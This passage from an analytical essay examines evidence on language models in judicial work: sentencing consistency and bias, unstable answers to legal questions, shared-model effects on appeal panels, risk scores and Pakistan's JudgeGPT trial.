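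A steady bias like the model's is easy to correct, but only if the court knows how large it is. If 24 months is the right sentence, subtracting eight months from every recommendation would reduce the model's error to 4, while no such adjustment would make the two judges agree. In an open case, however, nobody knows the right sentence. The model's consistency doesn't reveal the bias either, because a sentence of 32 months looks normal when every similar defendant gets about the same.

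### The retired judges

For *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon had 123 retired judges sentence the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude models. Some prompts contained only the case, some added worked examples and some asked for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. All the models were also closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves were. Perry and colleagues conclude that, with proper prompting, models can sentence more accurately than people.

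The finding on consistency is plausible, but it comes from comparing 123 people with a few systems. Posner and Saran, who also ran models repeatedly, accept that repeated runs are more like asking one person many times than asking many people. The comparison is still relevant to a defendant, who is now assigned one of many judges and might in future face the same model as everyone else.

The claim about accuracy is much weaker because the benchmark is the judges' own average. This sets their collective bias to zero by definition, so any harshness or prejudice they share disappears from the result. It also makes consistency look like accuracy. If judges average 26 months with a standard deviation of 10, a system that always answered 35 months would have a lower mean squared error than the judges (81 versus 100).

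Perry and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence. They call the judges' average a conservative benchmark and argue that a model that beats the judges even on this test is closer to any plausible right answer. This is true only if the models' average is close to the judges', or differs from it in the direction of the correct sentence. When the benchmark is the judges' average of 26 months, the model in the table has an error of 40, against 100 for the judges. If the correct sentence were 18 months, the model's error would be 200 and the judges' 164. Two cases are also too few to show how models would sentence thefts or frauds.

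A pilot study of real cases, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), partly answers the worry about harshness. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts', were about as severe, and were consistent across runs and models. The correlation alone would not rule out harshness, since a model that added eight months to every sentence the courts imposed would still correlate perfectly with them. The similar severity is more reassuring, but it shows only that the models resemble the courts, including in any errors the courts share.

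Low noise and bias can occur together. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models varied less than human jurors and were slower to convict, but showed the same psychological biases.

### One question asked twenty times

Models were much less steady on hard questions of law than on sentencing a fictional offender, a familiar task with a limited range of answers. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals that had split the judges two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model summarize each in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one for each side's best arguments, with the names changed. They then asked three other models which party should win, repeating each question 20 times in identical words with the "temperature", which controls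 randomness in word choice, set to zero.

| Model | Questions on which its answer changed at least once | Agreement with the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

In a later test on 50 of the questions, o1 itself changed its answer on 14 (28%), running at the higher temperature that OpenAI fixes for it.

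Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suspect that hardware causes a model's answers to vary between runs. Computers round numbers, so doing the same sums in a different order or on a different server can change a result slightly. If two words are almost equally probable, that slight change can alter which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite results and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One question depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models found this test met in some runs and not in others. A judge who received only one of the answers would have no reason to suspect that another run had reached the opposite result.

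The figures overstate the problem in one respect, because one different answer in 20 was enough to count a question as unstable. On many of their unstable questions, GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same answer nearly every time. Even if GPT-4o had split ten to ten on all of its unstable questions, two of its runs would have disagreed on fewer than a quarter of all the questions, whereas two judges picked at random from any of these panels would disagree two times out of three. That comparison is unfair to the judges, because Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Models would presumably be steadier on routine appeals.

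Still, judges are most likely to want help with hard cases. Nielsen and Swoopes, two Harvard researchers, warn that judges may rely more on AI when they are unsure, which is also when it may be more likely to fail. Running the request several times would help, because if the answers differ, the judge learns that the case is probably open.

### Asking a chatbot what words mean

Many American judges interpret a statute or contract according to its ordinary meaning, the way a typical English speaker would understand it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has proposed chatbots as one source of evidence for that meaning. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) describes Newsom's two experiments.

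The first was in *Snell* (2024), a dispute over whether a landscaper's insurance covered an injury on a trampoline he had installed at ground level. The policy covered "landscaping" without defining it. One dictionary limited the word to work with natural features, which would exclude a path, and another required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard. "As a lark", Newsom asked ChatGPT, and its broader definition matched his intuition. The answer did not decide the case, because the landscaper had said on his application that he did no work on playground equipment.

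In *Deleon* (2024), the court had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by holding him at gunpoint, which would mean a longer sentence. Judge Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase meant. Their definitions consistently required bodily contact or a device such as a rope, but Newsom still joined the court's ruling that pointing the gun was enough.

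Newsom mainly argues that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to comment threads. He also thinks judges would find it harder to pick a convenient chatbot answer than a convenient dictionary, at least if they disclose their method. He published his prompts in both cases. According to Harvard Law School, panellists at an event where he spoke agreed that a model should not make the final decision in a dispute.

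Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, dispute both points. The training text includes computer code and machine-written passages, and post-training rewards answers that raters like. When a model is asked about a word, its answer may repeat what people have written about the word instead of reflecting how they use it. No one can fully reproduce a chatbot's answer, because the company can change the hidden system prompt and earlier conversations can affect the reply.

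Waldon and colleagues tested for shopping with a small open model from the French company Mistral. When they asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping", the model's answer was that it can be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", the answer was that it typically is not. They used one small model and ran each prompt once, so the test shows only that a harmless-looking addition can reverse an answer. They also describe a test by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, who put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. The answer was yes 68 times, "could be, but not in the traditional sense" 18 times, and "could be, under certain conditions" 14 times. None was a flat no, so the answers varied more in emphasis than in substance.

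Larger tests found the same sensitivity to wording. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, had a computer rephrase each of five questions about contracts 2,000 times and found that several models' answers changed considerably with the phrasing. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered the loss in 138 scenarios, with each question phrased nine ways. The answer stayed the same across all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

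That result is less serious than it sounds, partly because some versions were confusing even for people, such as the one with the question of whether the model disagreed that John was not covered. Leaving out the four most problematic versions raises the share of unanimous answers to 33%, which is still low. Most of the models were also small, and several had no post-training. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine versions in about half the scenarios.

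Purushothama and colleagues also had survey answers from more than 1,300 Americans, so they could check accuracy as well as consistency. With the question phrasing that worked best and a cut-off chosen to suit the data, GPT-4 matched the majority's view in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched it in 61%. In one scenario, an artist fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. GPT-4's answers strongly favoured covering this as an escape of water, but only 17% of respondents agreed.

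Models may also misjudge whether a text is ambiguous, which matters to any court that wants software to treat open and settled questions differently. Scher tested GPT-4 Turbo on eight federal appeals and found that it disagreed with the court about ambiguity in four, which is no better than chance. However, eight cases is a very small sample, and judges themselves disagree about how clear a text must be. Sobel, Grimmelman and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, conclude that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. Waldon and colleagues would allow a narrower use, in which a judge asks a model for arguments she may have overlooked and assesses them herself. Unstable answers do less harm in this use, since a second run may add an argument the first one missed.

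### Results from newer models

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these experiments. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 500-question test, Choi's rephrasings or the insurance study on the models courts can buy now, and the more recent evidence comes from other tasks.

In the choice-of-law case, GPT-5 still gave the designated answer every time when Posner and Saran told it to consider how sympathetic the parties were. They see this as answering the concern about wording, but it does so only partly, because they changed the instructions in two ways, not 2,000, and precedent supported the designated answer. By contrast, the appeals on which the older models' answers changed with the wording had divided experienced judges.

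*Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers more models, but few of its questions concern law. Sixteen models picked the better of two answers to a request. On average, they repeated their verdicts about 94% of the time on an easier set and 91% on a harder one. Swapping the order of the answers changed the typical model's verdict in 9% of easy comparisons and 17% of hard ones. The best recent models were more consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated its verdict about 98% of the time on both sets, and swapping the order affected both it and Claude Opus 4.6 less on the harder set than on the easier one.

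*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 30 questions about ten contracts, asking each question three times under each of four conditions. Repeated runs of the same request disagreed in 6 of 90 comparisons under one condition and 9 of 90 under another. The model got 21 of the 30 questions right all 12 times. Some of its other answers were consistent but wrong, so a court that checked only whether the tool repeated itself would have counted those errors as successes.

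## Panels of judges and the effect of sharing one model

When a trial judge makes a mistake, whether or not they used software, the losing party's main remedy is an appeal, which several judges usually hear together. In the US federal courts of appeals, two of three votes decide the result.

One reason for using several judges is that the majority will be wrong less often than any one of them, if each judge is right more often than wrong and they make their mistakes in different cases. Judges also value the discussion. In *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals*, Kim quotes former chief judge Harry Edwards, who calls it "a process of dialogue, persuasion, and revision" that leads to better decisions. Kim notes that this is hard to test because people disagree about what makes one decision better than another.

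These two benefits are in tension, since judges who persuade one another are no longer independent. Political scientists have studied this influence for decades as panel effects, which are changes in a judge's vote caused by who else sits on the case. All of their studies concern human colleagues, so applying their findings to judges who share a language model is an inference.

### How far colleagues change a vote

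Random assignment of judges to panels lets researchers compare how similar judges vote alongside different colleagues. Revesz (1997), in *Environmental Regulation, Ideology, and the D.C. Circuit*, made this comparison for the federal appeals court in Washington, which hears many challenges to national regulations. He concluded that the ideology of a judge's two colleagues predicted her vote better than her own ideology did.

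*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) looked for the same pattern in 4,958 published decisions from 13 areas of law, and measured each judge's ideology by the party of the appointing president. Party made a difference in ten of the areas. The table shows how often judges in those ten areas cast a liberal vote, such as a vote for a worker who alleged discrimination.

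| Judge appointed by | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Republican president | 30% | 35% | 44% |
| A Democratic president | 45% | 51% | 63% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted almost exactly like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees. Which judges heard the case mattered a great deal to the parties. Across all 13 areas, panels of three Republican appointees reached a liberal result in 34% of cases, compared with 61% for panels of three Democratic appointees.

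Some of that gap would exist even if judges ignored one another, because majority voting magnifies small differences. Sunstein and colleagues estimated this effect using the areas where panels differed, in which Republican appointees cast liberal votes 34% of the time and Democratic appointees 50%. Panels of three independent judges voting at those rates would produce liberal majorities in 27% and 50% of cases, a gap of 23 points. The actual gap was 35 points, so like-minded judges seem to push one another further in the direction they already lean. The estimate is rough because these judges never vote alone, so nobody knows how they would vote without colleagues.

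In abortion and death penalty cases, however, a judge's vote varied with her own party but not with her colleagues', perhaps because judges hold such strong views on both issues. In criminal appeals, it varied with neither. The sample left out unpublished decisions, which are mostly easy cases.

A colleague's sex or race can matter too, but only in some kinds of case. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) used the same collection of votes, matching those that men cast alongside a woman with those of similar men on all-male panels. In sex discrimination cases, men were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to favour the person alleging discrimination when a woman sat with them. They found no consistent effect in the other 12 areas, including sexual harassment and abortion.

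Kastellec (2013), in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, examined 182 challenges to affirmative action programmes. Panels without a black judge upheld the programme in 53% of cases, and panels with at least one did so in 90%. Part of the gap arises because black judges are more often Democratic appointees. After allowing for this and other differences, Kastellec estimated that a black colleague made a nonblack judge about 20 percentage points more likely to uphold the programme. Only 30 panels included a black judge, so the exact size of this effect is uncertain. In death penalty appeals, Kastellec (2020) found that adding a black judge to a panel increased the chance of relief only when the defendant was black.

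### Persuasion, exposure and reluctance to dissent

A judge may change her vote because a colleague persuades her, or because she fears that a colleague will publicly expose a departure from the law. She may also still disagree but decide that a dissent, a separate opinion explaining why the majority is wrong, is not worth writing. Each of these would make mixed panels more moderate, so researchers need more detailed evidence to tell them apart.

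Cross and Tiller (1998), in *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*, looked for evidence that judges fear exposure. They studied decisions that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. made between 1991 and 1995 under *Chevron*, a rule that told courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned the rule in 2024. For each decision, Cross and Tiller worked out whether accepting the agency's reading would have suited the panel majority's politics.

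| Would accepting the agency's reading suit the majority? | Accepted by panels from one party | Accepted by mixed panels |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 71% (10 of 14) | 84% (37 of 44) |
| No | 33% (7 of 21) | 62% (47 of 76) |

When the rule went against the majority's politics, panels with a lone member from the other party followed it almost twice as often as panels without one. The top row helps rule out simple compromise as the explanation, because compromise would have led mixed panels to accept fewer of the readings that the majority liked, and they did not. A judge therefore seems to influence her colleagues most when the law supports her position.

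This evidence has weaknesses. It includes few one-party panels and supports almost no conclusions about all-Democratic ones. The rule also let courts reject a reading that plainly contradicted the statute, so a court that rejected a reading was not always disobeying the rule.

It is also unclear why a majority would care about exposure. The Supreme Court reviews few appeals, and in those years most of its members were Republican appointees, so Republican majorities in Washington had little to fear from it. Cross and Tiller suggest that the lone judge influences her colleagues directly, by making them notice that they are rationalising. In sex discrimination cases, Kim found no sign that panels were trying to avoid Supreme Court review, but votes on mixed panels did vary with the views of the full appeals court, which can rehear a panel's case. Linkous and Tiller, in *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing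 Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, reply that Kim was wrong to reject the exposure theory, because Kim's account leaves out the role of legal rules.

The evidence that judges are reluctant to dissent comes mostly from asylum appeals. In *Estimating Preferences of Circuit Judges*, Fischman (2011) reports that 95% of the asylum decisions he studied were unanimous, yet about half of the cases could have ended differently before another panel. A model in which judges are averse to dissenting fitted the votes substantially better than one in which all judges vote for the result they prefer. In *Interpreting Circuit Court Voting Patterns*, Fischman (2015) reanalysed 11 earlier studies and analysed three new sets of votes. He argues that judges respond to how their colleagues vote and not directly to who their colleagues are, and he found that this influence was very similar in almost every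 type of case. If judges followed their colleagues mainly because of those colleagues' expertise, the influence should vary more by subject.

Reluctance to dissent cannot explain everything, because it should draw an outnumbered judge towards the majority. In the studies of sex and race, the woman or the black judge was usually outnumbered, yet the other judges moved towards that judge's view. Boyd and colleagues think the men treated a woman's view of workplace discrimination as better informed than their own. The majority may also have wanted to avoid a dissent, or have traded something for the outnumbered judge's vote. In *Trading Votes for Reasoning*, Choi and Gulati examine whether judges on mixed panels trade their votes for influence over the wording of the opinion, an exchange that a count of votes would miss.

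A judge may sometimes influence colleagues without saying or doing anything. Kastellec describes an experiment with mock juries in which nonblack jurors who knew they would sit with black jurors were less likely to think a black defendant guilty, even before any discussion or open vote. Justice Antonin Scalia said that Thurgood Marshall, the first black member of the Supreme Court, "wouldn't have to open his mouth" to change how seriously his colleagues took race.

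Court records do not show what judges say to each other in private, so nobody has fully separated these causes. The difference matters for a court that uses AI because a model can supply arguments and point out that a draft ignores a precedent, but it cannot vote or publish a dissent, and it has no standing among colleagues.

### Three judges and one draft

Suppose an appeal depends on a question with a right answer, and each of three judges gets such questions wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be wrong, each with a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. All three are wrong 0.8% of the time. The majority is therefore wrong in 3 × 3.2% + 0.8% = 10.4% of cases, about half as often as a single judge.

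Now suppose that all three judges follow one model's draft, which is also wrong 20% of the time. The panel is then wrong in 20% of cases, because the judges all make the same errors. If they follow the draft in half of cases and decide independently in the rest, the panel is wrong in 15.2% of cases, halfway between 20% and the 10.4% rate for fully independent judges.

The panel is also wrong 15.2% of the time if each judge separately follows the draft half the time, because two judges who follow it make a majority. Keeping one judge away from the software therefore does not help if the other two rely on it. If only one judge follows the draft, the panel keeps the benefit of having three opinions. The next table shows how often the panel would be wrong with more accurate models, if judges who do not follow the draft are still wrong 20% of the time.

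| Model's error rate | One judge follows the draft | Two or three follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 10% | 7.2% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 5% |

A model that makes half as many mistakes as a judge still helps a three-judge panel more when one judge follows it than when all three do. Having all three follow it becomes the better choice only when its error rate falls below about 6%. A court could apply this by letting one judge use the tool and withholding its output from the others until they have formed provisional views.

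The calculation overstates how much a human panel reduces error. Judges read the same briefs and have had similar training, and the votes that Sunstein and colleagues analysed were clearly not independent. Having three judges therefore reduces error by less than the calculated fall from 20% to 10.4%, so a shared draft has less benefit to remove.

The calculations also depend on there being a right answer. In a case without one, such as the eviction dispute, sharing a draft makes it less likely that anyone on the panel will argue for the other reading. If three judges had each put the choice-of-law case to GPT-5 under the flexible test, where its answer never varied, they would probably have received the same answer and could easily have mistaken it for independent agreement.

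A less consistent model would give the three judges different answers more often. A majority vote would then cancel some of the random variation, but none of the bias that all the runs share.

Buying a different model for each judge would probably solve this only in part, because models from different developers make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Errors from three different models are likely to be more independent than errors from one shared model, but less independent than the calculation for three judges assumes.

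### One model at trial and on appeal

The trial judge and the appeal court may use the same software, as Copilot Chat makes possible in England and Wales. Suppose trial judges decide 1,000 cases by following a model that is wrong 20% of the time, and every loser appeals. The first column assumes a panel of three independent judges, each wrong 20% of the time, who consider each case afresh. The second assumes the panel follows the same model as the trial judges.

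| | Independent panel | Panel that follows the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trial rulings | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong rulings corrected | 179 | 0 |
| Right rulings overturned | 83 | 0 |
| Wrong results after the appeal | 104 | 200 |

Almost twice as many cases end wrongly with the shared model, but the number of reversals falls from 262 to none. Administrators often read a low reversal rate as a sign of good trial rulings, so they could conclude from the court's statistics that the rulings had improved.

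Real appeals correct less than the first column suggests. Most losing parties never appeal, and appeal courts usually accept the trial judge's findings of fact. A panel also would not follow a model every time. Appeal judges have a brief from the losing side explaining what went wrong, which the trial judge did not have. If the software gives that brief proper weight, its second answer may differ from its first. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

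Sharing one model also changes how errors spread between courts. Suppose 100 trial courts must interpret a new statute, and each has a 20% chance of misreading it. If they decide independently, about 20 will get it wrong. Their disagreement will be visible, and higher courts often take cases to resolve such disagreements. If all 100 rely on one model with the same error rate, there is an 80% chance that they are all right and a 20% chance that they are all wrong. The average number of errors is still 20, but when the model is wrong, no court disagrees, and a lawyer who searches for a contrary ruling finds none. If those rulings are then added to the collection that the tool searches, the tool repeats the mistake in later drafts and can cite 100 decisions that support it.

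Economists and computer scientists call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) proved that when several firms rank job applicants with the same algorithm, they can make worse hires overall than if each used its own judgement, even though the algorithm is more accurate than any single firm. Their proof does not transfer directly to courts, which do not compete for litigants the way firms compete for applicants. But it is still a reason not to judge a shared tool only by how well it serves one user. A court that tests a drafting tool on one judge's cases will learn nothing about what happens when her colleagues and the appeal court use it too.

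### A model that argues the other side

A court could also use a model to restore disagreement. The model would read the panel's draft and write the strongest honest case against it, rather than draft the ruling itself. For an eviction order based on an overstated notice, it would set out the precedents that require an exact sum and mention the tenant's two unanswered calls. This resembles the narrow use that Waldon and colleagues would allow.

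The lone judge in Cross and Tiller's work seems to have mattered most when she could point to a rule that the majority was neglecting. A model can do that in writing, which gives some reason for hope. But if Fischman is right that judges are influenced mainly by their colleagues' votes, a model's memo will have much less influence than a third judge, because a panel can ignore it without causing friction or provoking a dissent. A court could make the memo harder to ignore by requiring the panel to answer it in its opinion, although judges might come to treat this as a formality.

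Experiments outside the courts have produced mixed results on whether a devil's advocate helps a group. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) gave groups of non-judges an AI recommendation and, in some groups, added a language model that played devil's advocate. They found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the model argued against it. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who sincerely disagreed with a group prompted more and better ideas than people assigned to disagree. Software instructed to object to every draft is more like an assigned dissenter, and judges may learn to discount its objections.

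An opposing memo can also do harm. In Suttle's experiment, the model judges tended to side with the stronger advocate, whichever side it argued. Human judges may resist better, but a persuasive memo could still lead a panel to abandon a correct ruling. Suppose the panel's drafts are wrong 20% of the time. If the memos lead it to fix half of the wrong drafts and spoil 5% of the right ones, the error rate falls to 14%. If they lead it to fix only a fifth of the wrong drafts and spoil the same share of right ones, the error rate stays at 20% despite the extra reading. When 80% of drafts are right to begin with, the memos reduce errors only if the share of wrong drafts they fix is more than four times the share of right drafts they spoil.

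## Measuring how AI assistance changes decisions

The harm a shared draft can do depends on how often judges follow it, which only studies of people using the software can measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three easily confused questions: how well a tool does its job, how it compares with a judge working alone, and what the judge decides once she has it. An accurate tool may be less accurate than the judge. A tool that is more accurate than the judge changes nothing if she ignores it, and it can make her decisions worse if she follows it mostly when it is wrong.

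### Risk scores at bail and sentencing

Most of the evidence concerns risk scores, because researchers can check the scores' predictions. In one common test, they compare a person who went on to offend with a person who did not, and check whether the first had the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. Sarah Desmarais and colleagues (2021), whose findings Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, reviewed studies of six pretrial scores and found that the scores were right 64% to 73% of the time.

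Comparing a score with judges is harder, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose model predicted flight better than New York judges did, partly solved this by using the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. They found that judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as defendants with a 48% risk. Even a model trained only to copy the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it did not copy their inconsistencies. These models were built for research, but Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, which courts use, and found that it was wrong more often than judges and recommended cash bail too often.

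Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the same score in the first randomised field trial of its kind, which covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, decisions made with the score matched its advice about 70% of the time. Many of those decisions would have been the same without the score, so 70% is not the share that it changed. The trial found no significant difference between cases decided with and without the score in how often decisions were too lenient or too strict. With roughly 945 cases in each group, it could easily have missed a change of less than about six percentage points, but it would have detected a dramatic effect. If the score is less accurate than a judge, as Ben-Michael and colleagues found, there was also little accuracy to gain from using it.

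The design of the trial may have hidden part of the effect. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that only one judge took part and saw the score only in even-numbered cases. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who gets advice in only half of her cases may ignore it. She may also learn from the score and apply what she learns to the odd-numbered cases, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike. Raji and Liu add that a judge may stop responding to the score after too many high-risk warnings, or after seeing it proved wrong. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a whole court adopted the score.

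Virginia introduced a sentencing score in 2003 to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges often overrode its advice and followed it less over time. Overrides linked to a defendant's age, marriage or job tended to shorten sentences, while black defendants tended to get longer ones. They estimated that following the advice every time would have meant fewer and shorter prison sentences and slightly more reoffending. They had to assume that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, which ignores anything else the judge had noticed about them.

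Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) studied whether 62 judges improved bail decisions by overriding an algorithm's score. The judges who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. A court therefore cannot tell whether overrides add useful information or irrelevant prejudice just by counting how often judges disagree with a tool.

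Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had modest effects at most, and they find little evidence of automation bias. That is only partly reassuring about drafting software, because rejecting a draft takes more work than ignoring a score.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, report the first large field trial of a language model in a national court system. They built an assistant called JudgeGPT for Pakistan's trial courts, which have fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. The study included 1,559 volunteers, about half of the country's trial judges.

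JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and draws on a collection of 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes. When a judge types a request, the software searches this collection by keyword and gives the model the ten best-matching passages. The answer cites them in footnotes that the judge can open. The system prompt, which judges cannot see or change, describes JudgeGPT as a "helpful legal assistant" for research, summaries, drafting, translation and administrative work, and instructs it to cite only the cases it has been given. The published wording does not instruct it to treat the parties even-handedly or to point out questions that the law leaves open.

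The researchers randomly assigned judges to three groups. The first group was much larger than the others because the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges, asked for more places in it.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| Access only | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Comparison | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

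Each course had six evening lectures over three weeks. The targeted course let judges practise on JudgeGPT and taught them to check its answers against the sources.

Training greatly increased use. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for judges with access only. Monthly users of JudgeGPT peaked at 692 in March 2025 and had fallen to 234 by May 2026, although some may have moved to other products.

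In the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the comparison group said they used AI at work at least once or twice a week. The figure was only about 13 percentage points higher for judges with targeted training. The trial therefore compared more AI use with less, which would make any effect of AI on decisions harder to detect.

A language model sorted the judges' conversations by task. On average, 40% of a judge's conversations included general questions about the law, 17% asked for improvements to existing text and 15% asked for new text. About 8% asked what to decide in a particular case. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" Targeted training led judges to ask for more editing and summaries and to ask fewer general legal questions, which it had warned were risky.

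Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker, which fits most of the conversations. But in 18% of them, on average, the judge asked the model to choose the outcome, supply the reasoning or write the ruling with little guidance beyond the facts. The model's values are most likely to matter in these conversations.

### Did JudgeGPT speed up the courts?

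Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They checked whether the number of resolved cases rose more between earlier years and 2024 in districts where that share was higher. In the median district, where about 20% of judges had been trained, they estimate that the courts resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total.

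This estimate uses only the first 487 judges to be trained. It does not compare the three groups, because the statistics end in 2024 and the access-only and comparison groups did not start until February 2025. A district's share also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered, which was not random, so districts with many volunteers may have been improving for other reasons.

Courts across Pakistan resolved about 5.0 million cases in 2024, up from 3.3 million in 2023, a far larger rise than a tool used by a few hundred judges could explain. The researchers' method removes the average national change, but some of the surge's effect would remain in the results if its cause was stronger in districts with many trained judges.

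The estimate is hard to reconcile with how little the judges used the tool. The researchers calculate that each trained judge resolved about 462 more cases a year, an increase of a third. That is about nine more cases a week, yet the typical trained judge sent the tool only about five prompts a week. The course may have changed how judges worked in other ways, or colleagues may have picked up the trained judges' methods, but more likely the estimate is too high. The paper's summary statistics also list shares of trained judges in a district as high as 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. If the main calculation included values like that, a few districts could have largely determined the estimate.

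Researchers often register a trial's outcomes before they see the data, so that they can't pick the most impressive results afterwards. The plan for this trial mentioned reducing backlogs as an aim, but the outcomes it listed were attendance, use of the tool, judges' opinions about AI and the text of their judgments. Mehmood and colleagues added resolved cases and appeals later because, they explain, the court records were not available when they registered the trial. However, the estimate stayed positive when they left out one region at a time. JudgeGPT plausibly saved some judges time, but another court should not base its plans on the 6.3% estimate.

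The appeal rate fell by less than 1% in districts with more trained judges, and the statistical evidence for that fall is weak. These were appeals to other judges in the same trial-court system, because rulings from the higher courts will take years. An unchanged appeal rate is also limited evidence of quality, because a party appeals only if she notices a mistake and can afford to challenge it.

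### What the judgments showed about quality and bias

Pakistan does not systematically digitise trial-court judgments, so the researchers used about 4,000 that judges had submitted for their courses. Judges may have submitted their better work. Detection software classified about 15% of the text in the comparison group's judgments as AI-generated, and the estimated share was 8.5 percentage points higher for judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training.

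To measure quality, Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to compare judgments that the same judge wrote before and after the course. The model rated the later judgment higher about 59% of the time for judges with targeted training and 42% for the comparison group, but the difference could be due to chance. The model may also be biased towards prose that another model has polished. Two Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs, and their choices matched the model's 71% of the time, almost as often as they matched each other's (73%), so the model's ratings capture something that lawyers value. The length and readability of the judgments did not clearly change.

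The researchers also had a model score each judgment from 0 to 3 for language biased against women and for unnecessary appeals to Islamic authority. They found no significant effect of JudgeGPT on either score, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The average score for bias against women was 0.26 in the comparison group, and the margin of error allows for an increase of more than half. Gender was relevant in only about 39% of the judgments, so averaging across all of them would dilute any change in those cases.

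A larger gap is that Mehmood and colleagues did not record which side won. They mention "case outcomes" when they conclude that bias did not increase, but they scored only the language. In the eviction example, a draft that says "The notice overstated the arrears by about 8%" and orders the tenant out would score 0. If JudgeGPT had led judges to favour landlords, banks or husbands in open cases, this trial would not have detected it. The researchers could still check by recording the winner in each judgment and comparing the three groups, although the judgments that judges chose to submit may not be typical.

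### Checking default judgments in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. In debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants respond. The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in these cases each year. They spend about four minutes on each, although state law sets more than a dozen requirements.

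Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) began *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* by auditing 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a company that buys unpaid debts. Three trained law students checked each case independently, and the audit used their majority view on each requirement. In 4% of the cases, the court should not have given judgment, for example because the company had sued too late. In 10%, the sum should have been lower, and 32% had mistakes that the company should have corrected before the court ruled.

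The researchers then worked with the court's judges and lawyers to build a tool called the Default Assistant. For each requirement, the software retrieves the relevant pages and uses a language model (GPT-4.1) to pick out quotations and tables. The software searches for these in the original file and discards any it can't find. The model then assesses whether the company has met the requirement, and the reviewer can click through to the highlighted passage.

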